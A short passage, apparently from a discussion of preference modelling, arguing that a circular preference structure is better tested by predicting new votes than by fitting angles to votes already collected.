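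In cases like these, a developer can work out the angles before collecting any votes. If the preferences are circular, a new starting time should beat the times less than 12 hours after it and lose to the rest, a prediction that could easily fail. Angles fitted to votes on existing responses are much weaker evidence of a circular structure, because a flexible model may find a circle even when the raters weren't judging anything circular.
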